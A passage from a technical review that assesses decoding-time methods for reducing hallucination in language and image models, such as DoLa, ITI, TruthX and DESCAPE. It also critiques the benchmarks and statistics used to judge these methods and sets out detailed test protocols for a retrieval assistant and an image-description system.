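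Even the corrected gain on LLaMA 7B required switching off DoLa's plausibility constraint. With the usual threshold of 0.1, MC2 was only 0.44. Switching off the constraint is harmless when the candidate answers are fixed in advance, but it could let DoLa promote absurd tokens when the model writes its own answers.

DoLa raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy from 58% to 63% on FACTOR, a test in which the model has to pick the correct continuation of a news article. No other model gained more than about a point. DoLa therefore seems to work on the model family it was designed on.

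### Open answers from newer models

The scoring error doesn't affect DoLa's open-ended answers, because greedy decoding picks the same token with or without a softmax. Da Silva and colleagues didn't rerun the open-ended version of the test, because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 models needed for the judge.

*Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested DoLa on open answers. The share of true answers fell on all three models, from 62.9% to 57.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 65.0% to 58.4% on Qwen2.5 7B, and by less than half a percentage point on Mistral 7B. The share of informative answers also fell on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, so these two models didn't show the trade-off between truth and informativeness seen on LLaMA-33B.

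In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), DoLa scored below ordinary decoding on all nine tests with Llama 3 8B. With Llama 2 7B, it scored higher on four and lower on five. Both papers present rival methods, so their authors had little reason to tune DoLa carefully, but their results agree with those of Da Silva and colleagues, who had no rival method to promote.

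Da Silva and colleagues' explanation is that, in most of their models, true and false answers rise sharply in probability at the same layer, so the earlier layers carry little information about which is true. For example, if an early layer gives two answers probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0003, the contrast triples the odds of the first answer over the second, though nothing suggests that such a difference has to do with facts. Huang makes the same point more generally, writing that disagreement between layers does not show whether an answer is factual.

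It is unclear why LLaMA 7B is different. Da Silva and colleagues suspected the cause was a second stage of training that many recent models go through, but OLMo showed the sharp late rise after 100 billion tokens of training, long before that stage. They found no pattern in the models' architectures either.

### Steering towards true answers

Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the outputs of attention heads that separate true statements from false ones. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found these heads in LLaMA-7B by training a classifier on each head's outputs, using 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA labelled true or false. The most accurate classifier was right 83.3% of the time. ITI shifts each selected head's output by a chosen number of standard deviations, in the direction from its typical output on false answers to its typical output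 on true ones.

ITI raised the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Shifting the model's activations further made answers more truthful but less helpful. The directions of the shift come from TruthfulQA, so the result shows mainly that ITI can steer a model away from the kind of misconception in that test. Li and colleagues found smaller gains on three tests with other kinds of questions.

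The ITI paper motivates its method with a gap of 40 percentage points between the classifier's accuracy and the model's own. That gap probably exaggerates how much the model "knows" but doesn't write, because the classifier would score 50% by guessing, while a model that has to write an answer has no such baseline.

TruthX, a later method of the same type, edits internal states in what *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) calls a "truthful space". It changes the outputs of both the attention and the feed-forward parts of the model.

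### Higher scores from fewer answers

In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested these methods and induced-hallucination contrast on the chat versions of Llama 2. Induced-hallucination contrast penalises tokens to which a deliberately weakened copy of the model gives high probability. The table shows FActScore results for the 13-billion-parameter model. The last two columns are rough calculations from the other columns, per 100 biographies requested.

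| Method | Requests answered | Facts per answer | FActScore | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 77.0% | 37.6 | 52.5% | 1,520 | 1,380 |
| DoLa | 55.8% | 46.7 | 59.8% | 1,560 | 1,050 |
| Induced-hallucination contrast | 46.9% | 43.4 | 59.5% | 1,210 | 820 |
| ITI | 78.9% | 34.5 | 55.3% | 1,500 | 1,220 |

Induced-hallucination contrast raised the score by seven points, but with it the model declined more than half of the requests. The extra refusals alone could explain the gain. If the method's only effect were to make the model decline 30 more requests in every 100, the score would still rise from 52.5% to 59.5%, provided the biographies it no longer wrote had averaged about 42%. That average is plausible, since Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score ranged from 80% for well-known people to 16% for obscure ones.

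Declining to write about obscure people may be right, but it is a different benefit from knowing more about them, and FActScore doesn't separate the two. Even without any intervention, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only 37.5% of the requests but scored 63.8%, compared with 52.5% for the larger model.

DoLa's result looks better, because the number of supported facts stayed about the same while unsupported ones fell by a quarter. But users get longer biographies of fewer people. Oddly, DoLa made this model refuse much more often, even though it had nearly eliminated refusals on LLaMA-33B. ITI is the only method in the table that raised the score without reducing the share of requests answered, but it slightly lowered the smaller model's score, from 63.8% to 62.4%.

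### When the prompt contains new facts

Bi and colleagues also tested whether these methods make a model keep relying on what it learned in training when the prompt contradicts it. They used MQuAKE, a set of multi-step reasoning questions that come with altered facts. In one example, the prompt gives Stan Lee as the creator of the television show WWE Velocity and German as the official language of the US. The model must name the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen, and the expected answer is German. The prompt also contains worked examples whose answers follow the altered facts.

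The figures are the percentages of expected answers:

| Method | Llama 2 7B, 3 examples | Llama 2 7B, 10 examples | Llama 2 13B, 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 68.5 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| DoLa | 52.3 | 66.5 | 58.3 |
| Induced-hallucination contrast | 50.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 |
| ITI | 51.9 | 67.5 | 64.3 |
| TruthX | 26.7 | 32.7 | not tested |

Every method lowered the score in every setting. TruthX had the best TruthfulQA results on the 7B model, where it raised MC1 from 37.6% to 54.2%, but it did by far the worst here. More worked examples helped all the methods but didn't close the gap.

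Bi and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfidence in the model's memory. As evidence, they report that in about 2,000 answers, every method lowered the average probability of the new fact's key tokens and raised that of the old fact's.

That supports their explanation, but other things probably contributed. Some of the wrong answers didn't follow the format of the worked examples, and the paper doesn't report how many. The methods may also have weakened the model's reasoning in general. Each method's accuracy on the same questions without altered facts would help separate these causes, but the main results don't include it.

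### Is it a fault to resist the text?

MQuAKE scores the answer "English" in the example above as wrong, though a user who wants the truth would consider it right. The study calls its measure context-faithfulness, and when a prompt contains a planted falsehood, a lower score can mean more accurate answers. Open models tend to repeat false passages even when they have learned the correct answer, so making them rely somewhat less on the prompt could be useful.

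The same resistance is a fault when the text is more recent than the model's knowledge. If a prompt includes the news that a new mayor took office last week, the model's memory is out of date, and a method that strengthens memory makes the false answer more likely. Resistance is also a fault when the user wants an answer based on the text whether or not it is true, as with a novel, a hypothetical case or a summary. The worked examples in MQuAKE in effect serve as an instruction to answer this way.

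MQuAKE can't show which effect would dominate in practice, because its altered facts are counterfactual, but a rough calculation is possible. With three examples, the 7B model gave 16 fewer expected answers per 100 when it used DoLa. Suppose all 16 reverted to the answer in the model's memory, and that DoLa makes the model equally likely to reject updates and falsehoods. DoLa would then improve accuracy only if more than half of the texts that contradict the model's memory were false. The real threshold must be higher, because a badly formatted answer is useless whether the text is true or false.

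Methods that strengthen a model's use of its own knowledge also don't reliably protect it from false text in the prompt. *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) put fabricated details into prompts based on Yelp data. The unmodified model was right 57.1% of the time, and it was right less often with DoLa.

### Two methods from 2026

Ryu and colleagues' method, DESCAPE, changes which tokens contrastive decoding rewards. They find the block of layers that contributes most to correct answers by switching off the feed-forward parts of one block at a time. They then measure how much each candidate token's log probability drops when that block is off. Ordinary contrastive decoding would reward the tokens with the largest drop. DESCAPE rewards a moderate drop and penalises a very large one, because hallucinated tokens showed unusually large drops more often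 than other tokens did. A small trained network estimates the drop, which avoids a second pass through the model.

DESCAPE is a form of beam search, so plain beam search is the fairest comparison:

| Model and test | Ordinary decoding | Beam search | DESCAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, FActScore | 47.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, true answers on TruthfulQA | 62.9% | 63.6% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, informative answers on TruthfulQA | 69.9% | 71.3% | 78.2% |
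| Mistral 7B, FActScore | 47.0 | 48.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, FActScore | 40.7 | 41.4 | 40.8 |

The 20-point gain on Llama 3.1 is the largest in the paper, and neither of the other two models gains nearly as much. The main results don't include the share of requests answered, so it is hard to know how much of the gain reflects fewer or shorter biographies. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 shows the same pattern as LLaMA-33B with DoLa. The combined score is higher and more answers are informative, but slightly fewer are true.

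Two further tests use general knowledge questions. On Natural Questions, the share of Llama 3.1's answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 10.1% to 1.8%. A more lenient score based on shared words fell only from 25.2 to 23.4, so most of the change is probably in the form of the answers. On TriviaQA, DESCAPE beat ordinary decoding on all three models but did worse than beam search on Llama 3.1.

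The other method, DeLask, partly skips layers. At each layer in the second half of the model, it checks whether the predicted probabilities have started to move in the opposite direction from the layer before. If so, it mixes the layer's state with the previous layer's state. On Llama 3 8B, it improved all nine test scores, by 0.2 to 2 points. MC1 on TruthfulQA rose most, from 39.7% to 41.7%.

The consistency across tests is encouraging, but the TruthfulQA figure is the best result from a search over settings on that same test. One of those settings is supposed to control how strongly DeLask reacts to a reversal. With the published formula, every value tried gives the current layer a weight between 0.475 and 0.5, so the mixture is always close to half and half. MC1 still varied between 39.9% and 41.7% across these nearly identical versions. This 1.8-point spread is almost as large as the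 whole gain, so much of the gain looks like noise.

### How much TruthfulQA can show

Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the 817 questions because GPT-3 did not consistently answer them correctly, and wrote the other 380 with that experience in mind. The questions therefore target the weaknesses of a 2020 model, and a newer model may have quite different ones. Outside researchers who checked samples of the questions disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, although Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the checkers' mistakes. A gain of one or two points on this test is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

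The sham method also shows that the answer options are biased towards the longest one being true. Adding a large constant to every token makes the longest option score highest almost every time, and this gave most models an MC2 of 0.6 or more. Li and colleagues count an average of 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones per question, so only about 44% of the options are true, and the longest must be true much more often than that. A method that raises the probability of long, careful statements could therefore gain on the multiple-choice version without making the model more accurate.

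Lin and colleagues also intended TruthfulQA for models whose developers had not used its questions as examples, and they chose their own prompts and settings without using it. Later work has been less strict. Chuang and colleagues chose DoLa's layers on one half of TruthfulQA and tested the method on the other half. ITI's directions come from TruthfulQA answers, and DeLask's reported settings are the ones that scored best on TruthfulQA.

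## How should a method be tested before it is trusted?

We can reasonably trust a decoding-time intervention on a task once it has beaten simpler, equally tuned alternatives on models and questions its designers did not use, without losing correct answers or other abilities. Most of the methods above failed some part of this test or were never tested this way. Each step below rules out a particular false conclusion.

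### Start with cheaper ways to get the same score

| Comparison run | What to do | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Run it with and without the method | The contrast helped, when less randomness did |
| Constraint alone | Sample with the plausibility constraint but no reference pass | The reference pass helped, when dropping unlikely tokens did |
| One constant | Add the same number to the logit of "yes" on every question | The model sees better, when only its threshold moved |
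| Matched noise | Replace the corrections with random numbers of the same mean and spread | The corrections carry information about the image or passage |
| Plain prompt | Ask for the desired behaviour in a sentence | The second pass is worth its cost |

These worries are realistic, since greedy decoding, a constant and random noise have each beaten VCD in some test on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

For the noise run, Bendre and colleagues also limited the random numbers to the range of the real corrections. A stricter test would give each question the real correction computed for a different question. This would keep the sizes of the corrections exactly the same and remove only their match with the image. Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026) ran a similar check in *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, on a method that lowers a word's score when the image supports it less than is usual for that word. The words' usual levels of support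 fitted new images better than any of 1,000 random reassignments of those levels to words. So the levels are real properties of the words, but this result alone doesn't show that using them makes captions more truthful.

Open-ended tasks have no "yes" to shift, so they need a different control. For captions, the closest equivalent is adding a constant to the score of the token that ends the text. A method that varies its strength from token to token, such as ACD, can be compared with the same formula at one fixed strength. If the fixed version does equally well, varying the strength has no benefit.

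A single badly worded prompt is a weak baseline. Hagström and colleagues prepared 12 prompts for each dataset, half written by people and half by language models, and chose among them separately for each model.

All of these runs need as much tuning as the method itself. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined min-p, a sampling rule that works like the plausibility constraint. In one experiment, min-p's designers had tried about twice as many settings for it as for nucleus sampling, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling. When Schaeffer and colleagues reran a mathematics test and compared each rule's best score after trying equal numbers of settings, from 1 to 100, min-p's advantage largely disappeared.

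Chance alone can produce a respectable gain. Suppose a method has no real effect, but on 13% of 500 questions it turns a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Its measured accuracy will typically rise or fall by about 1.6 points. A designer who tries 20 settings of such a method and keeps the best would report an average gain of about three points if the chance changes were independent across settings, and somewhat less if the settings were similar. To prevent this, testers should choose settings on one set of questions and report results on another.

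If a method fails to beat the comparison runs, testers also need to know that they could have detected a real effect. They can check this with an artificial correction like Bendre and colleagues' oracle control.

### Change the evidence and keep the question

A method that always strengthens the passage will look good if every passage in the test is right, and one that always strengthens memory will look good if every passage is false. The test therefore needs several kinds of passage:

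| Question | Passage | Right answer | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Correct: names Canberra | Canberra | Resisting the text is harmless |
| The same | False: names Sydney | Canberra | Following the text makes answers truer |
| The same | Irrelevant: a history of Australian railways | Canberra | The method copes with poor search results |
| Who is mayor? | Newer than the model's training: names Okada | Okada | Trusting memory makes answers truer |

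The last row needs separate questions about facts that changed after the model's training. Testers should first ask these without a passage and keep only those where the model gives the old answer (Ruiz in this example). Otherwise, they may be testing facts the model never learned, where it abandons its answer much more easily.

The wording of the false passage also matters. Huang describes research in which models readily accepted a coherent false account when it was their only outside source, more readily than experiments with swapped names had suggested. Testing with swapped names alone could therefore make a method look safer than it is. Huang also suggests varying the date, the source and the user's instruction while keeping the candidate answers the same. Testers would then report how often the model switches to the passage's answer when it should and when it shouldn't.

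For images, the equivalent is to show the same scene with the object present, absent and obscured. *BEAF* (2024) is a benchmark that tests a model with the same question before and after an object is edited out of a picture. One of its scores counts only the questions that the model answers correctly both times. A model that always says "yes" gets half of the individual answers right but scores zero on such pairs. A threshold shift can still change the paired score, so testers need the hit and false-alarm rates as well. They should also check that the edit leaves no visible traces that could reveal the answer.

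In the obscured version, a patch covers the place where the object was. The right answer is "can't tell", because, as Huang points out, "absent" and "not visible" are different judgments. A method that only discourages object words would do well when the object is absent, but would wrongly say "no" in the obscured version.

### Count corrections and new errors separately

Suppose a baseline gets 350 of 500 questions right. A method corrects 40 of its errors and breaks 25 of its right answers:

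| | Right with the method | Wrong with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the baseline | 325 | 25 |
| Wrong with the baseline | 40 | 110 |

Accuracy rises by three points, from 70% to 73%. Huang recommends two further figures. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers the method corrects, here 40 ÷ 150, or 27%. The harm rate is the share of right answers it makes wrong, here 25 ÷ 350, or 7%. On another task with the same rates, the method would lower accuracy if the baseline got more than 79% right, which the net gain alone would not show.

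McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) calls the standard test for such pairs, shows whether the gain could be chance. It uses only the b corrections and c new errors, because questions with the same result in both runs say nothing about a difference:

`chi-square = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = 15² ÷ 65 = 3.46`

This gives a p-value of about 0.06, meaning that if each changed answer were equally likely to be a correction or a new error, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 6% of the time. A common variant, used in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring it and gives about 0.08. Either way, the three-point gain is suggestive but could well be chance.

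Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions that would settle the matter. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, it comes to

`N = 7.85 × (d − g²) ÷ g²`

where g is the true gain and d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two runs is right. With g = 0.03 and d = 0.13, N is about 1,126. With only 500 questions, a real gain of this size would reach significance less than half the time. The number depends heavily on how many answers the method changes:

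| Corrections and new errors in 500 | Net gain | p-value | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 0 | 3 points | 0.0001 | 254 |
| 40 and 25 | 3 points | 0.06 | 1,126 |
| 115 and 100 | 3 points | 0.31 | 3,743 |

Detecting a one-point gain with d = 0.13 would take about 10,200 questions, more than the 9,000 in all three MSCOCO variants of POPE combined. Those variants also provide less information than 9,000 separate questions would, because they share their "yes" questions.

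If the model misreads a photograph, the error can also affect its answers to several of the six questions about that photograph. If the changes in answers about the same photograph had a correlation of 0.1, testers would need about 1.5 times as many questions. Bendre and colleagues allow for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole photographs instead of single questions.

If the finished system will use sampling, testers should draw several answers per question and average their scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to calculate the resulting gain in precision. Averaging reduces the random variation between answers to the same question, but it can't make up for having too few questions.

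Before the test, testers should set g to the smallest gain that would matter to them. An observed gain may be too high by chance, and adding questions until the p-value falls below 0.05 would make false positives much more likely.

### Compare at equal coverage

A system can also reduce its errors by declining to answer. Coverage, C, is the share of questions it answers, and R is the share of those answers that are wrong. The error per question asked is C × R. Suppose a baseline answers all of 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, while a method answers 60 and gets 12 wrong:

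| | Baseline | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, C | 100% | 60% |
| Error among answers, R | 30% | 20% |
| Error per question, C × R | 30% | 12% |
| Correct answers | 70 | 48 |

Both error rates are lower with the method, but the user gets 22 fewer correct answers. Testers can check separately whether the method is better at selecting which questions to decline by having the baseline drop its 40 least confident answers. They can measure confidence by the probability the model gave its answer or by how often repeated samples agree.

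If the baseline's confidence were unrelated to correctness, the 40 dropped answers would include about 12 wrong ones. That would leave 18 errors among the remaining 60 answers, or 30%, and the method would be clearly better. But if 22 of the dropped answers were wrong, only 8 errors would remain, or 13%, and the baseline would beat the method without any contrast. The two tie if 18 of the dropped answers are wrong. Repeating this comparison at every level of coverage gives a risk-coverage curve, which shows whether one system is better throughout.

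*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows how much coverage matters. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B gave acceptable answers to the same share of questions, 38.8%. But Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma only 2.5%.

### Decide what a wrong answer costs

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests encourage guessing, because they give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen level of confidence. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

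`p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)`

which is positive only if p is greater than t. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula yields 3.) The same baseline and method now score as follows:

| Penalty | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Baseline | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 48 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 36 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 12 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | −60 |

The method scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.2 times the credit for a right one. If the penalty is more than 4 times the credit, a system that declined every question would beat both. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of knowledge across many fields, sets the penalty equal to the credit.

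A single penalty makes sense only if all wrong answers do equal harm and declining to answer is always equally unhelpful. Neither is true of most uses. A wrong dose, for example, is worse than a wrong middle name. An answer that gives the right year but leaves out the day also fits none of the three categories. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harms. They suggest stating the penalty in the prompt so that every model is tested under the same known rule.

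A decoding test should give the baseline and the method the same statement at several values of t. As t rises, a good system would answer fewer questions and get a larger share of those right. If the number of questions the method answers hardly changes, the contrast may have weakened the model's response to the instruction.

### Check the measuring instruments

Many of the errors that Neuhaus and Hein found in POPE's "yes" labels involve similar objects, such as a scooter marked as a motorcycle or parsley marked as broccoli. Correcting the labels almost doubled most models' false alarms on the random variant; InternVL2.5-26B's rose from 60 to 111. The right answer is "yes" for only about 43% of the questions that remain after the correction, so testers should count hits and false alarms directly instead of deriving them from accuracy.

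Label errors especially distort comparisons that rank answers by confidence. *SpecLook* (2026), which proposes a faster way for models to inspect images, reports 234 apparent errors among the POPE answers that the system gave after a single view. With corrected labels, 137 of those answers, more than half, were right, and 41 concerned ambiguous cases.

**Objects outside CHAIR's list.** CHAIR ignores anything outside its list of 80 objects, such as an invented curtain. *OVFact* (2025) notes that captions can even improve their score by naming only such objects. Testers can have people list everything visible in a sample of photographs, or use a newer measure with an open vocabulary. The newer measures need checking too, since *OVFact* says that one of them, ALOHa, favours shorter captions.

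An answer that fails an exact match may be valid but missing from the reference list, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. People should therefore read a sample of the answers that changed from right to wrong, and of those that changed from wrong to right.

Some language models used as judges grade longer answers more highly, but the evidence is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on one test, but warns against generalising from that result. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred answers lengthened with filler, while Claude tended to prefer the shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Testers should therefore check the judge they plan to use by showing it the same answers with and without filler, or in a more confident style. They should also hide which system wrote each answer and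 compare a sample of the judge's grades with grades given by people.

### Use new models and tasks, and limit the losses

Designers usually choose a method's settings, and sometimes develop its whole rationale, using particular models. Results on those models can be misleading, as DoLa's clear gains on the first LLaMA models and losses on Qwen 2 show. The test should include at least two model families that the designers didn't use, one of them recent, and at least one kind of task they didn't use.

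Testers also need to decide beforehand how much loss in the model's other abilities they will accept. Suppose the limit is two points on a set of general questions. The whole 95% confidence interval for the change in score should then lie above −2 points. Finding no significant loss isn't enough, because a small test would rarely detect one. If the method leaves overall accuracy unchanged but changes whether the answer is right on 10% of questions, a test with about 2,000 questions has an 80% chance of meeting this standard.

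Testers should also name one main result in advance, because a designer with 12 results to choose from can almost always find a favourable one. In the data from min-p's human evaluation, Schaeffer and colleagues found a significant advantage for min-p in five of 12 comparisons, but in only one after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### A test plan for a retrieval system

Suppose a library has an assistant that answers questions from news articles, and wants to add a method that varies how much the article influences each token. The numbers below are illustrative.

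1. **Measure the mix.** Staff check the articles retrieved for 300 real requests. They find that 75% are correct and concern facts the model could have learned, 10% are correct but newer than its training, 5% are false and 10% are irrelevant.
2. **Write the questions.** They prepare 1,200 questions about stable facts, each with a correct, a false and an irrelevant article, and 1,200 about facts that changed after training, each with a current article. That makes 4,800 prompts. A further 400 questions serve only for tuning.
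3. **Choose the rivals.** These are greedy decoding with the article, greedy decoding without it, the best of 12 prompts, the method's formula at one fixed strength, and the method with shuffled corrections. If the assistant uses sampling, the constraint alone joins the list. Each rival gets as many settings as the method. The rival that does best on the tuning questions becomes the main opponent.
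4. **Run two models.** The designers have used neither. Every system may decline, and all get the same statement of what a wrong answer costs.
5. **Grade the answers.** A model judge accepts different wordings, and two people who don't know which system wrote the answers check 300 of them.

The method succeeds if, on both models, it gives more correct answers per 100 questions than its main competitor and no more wrong ones, with the four kinds of article weighted by their real proportions. This would be an improvement whatever the penalty for errors. The 95% interval for the gain in correct answers should lie above zero. For each kind of article, the interval should also exclude a loss of more than four points, so that a large gain on false articles can't offset a failure on new ones in the overall result. On 2,000 questions from other tasks, the interval should exclude a loss of more than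 two points.

If 13% of results change, this design has more than an 80% chance of detecting a true weighted gain of 2.5 points on each model.

### A test plan for an image system

Suppose an archive wants a model to describe its photographs and to answer questions about whether an object is in them.

1. **Label the photographs.** Two people list the visible objects in 1,200 of the archive's own photographs and mark unclear cases. They don't see the model's captions, and they aren't limited to the MSCOCO categories. Another 300 photographs serve for tuning.
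2. **Make the variants.** For 600 photographs, an editor removes one object in one copy and covers it in another. The model gets the same question about all three versions and can answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell".
3. **Choose the rivals.** For captions, these are greedy decoding, greedy decoding that stops earlier, a prompt to mention only what is clearly visible, and shuffled corrections. For questions, a constant on "yes" replaces early stopping. The constraint alone belongs in both groups if the archive plans to use sampling.
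4. **Match the operating points.** On the tuning photographs, testers set the early stopping so that it names as many real objects as the method does, and the constant so that it produces as many false alarms.
5. **Run two models from different families**, including one on which the designers never tuned the method.

To succeed on captions, a method must produce fewer captions with a false object than both greedy decoding and early stopping, and the 95% interval for each difference must exclude zero. The share of real objects mentioned must also fall by less than two percentage points. A test with 1,200 captions is enough to detect a four-point improvement if captions change as often as they did in Shin's experiment with a noised-image contrast.

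On questions, the method should find more of the objects that are present than the constant does at the same false-alarm rate. It should also get more of the before-and-after pairs right and answer "can't tell" at least as often for covered objects. The two-point limit on other abilities applies here too. If the method passes only on captions, the archive has grounds to use it for captions but not for questions.

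### What this costs, and who already does it

Tests with short answers need little computing. Huo and colleagues' timed POPE runs each took less than an hour, and Bendre and colleagues did all their experiments on one modest graphics processor. Tuning can need much more. Schaeffer and colleagues' sweeps across nine models and 31 temperatures took about 6,000 hours on a high-end processor.

People's time probably costs more. At five minutes per article, preparing and checking the library's 4,800 prompts would take 400 hours. A smaller organisation could start with the comparison runs on a few hundred of its own questions, which would be enough to reject a method that does much worse than greedy decoding.

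The comparison should also account for the computation the method uses. VCD takes about twice as long as ordinary decoding, so a fair test would compare it with the unmodified model given a second run to check its draft.

Published studies already follow many of the steps, though none of those below follows them all:

| Part of the protocol | Studies that include it |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding and the constraint alone | Yin and colleagues, Bendre and colleagues |
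| A constant, matched noise and a check that the test is sensitive | Bendre and colleagues |
| Correct, false and irrelevant passages, with separate tuning questions | Hagström and colleagues |
| Hallucination together with information and other abilities | Fazli and colleagues |
| Corrected POPE labels | *SpecLook* |
| Greedy baseline, separate calibration images and 11 models | Jeong and colleagues |

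Most of these are critiques or benchmarks, but the last proposes a method, and its results show why the remaining steps matter. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method lowered the share of captions with a false object from 52.6% to 44.8%, while F1 for objects stayed at about 81. If that F1 combines precision and recall in the usual way, recall fell by about two points. The early-stopping results in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* suggest that ending captions sooner could achieve about six points of that eight-point reduction with the same loss of recall. The main results don't include a run that only ends captions sooner, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better use of the image.
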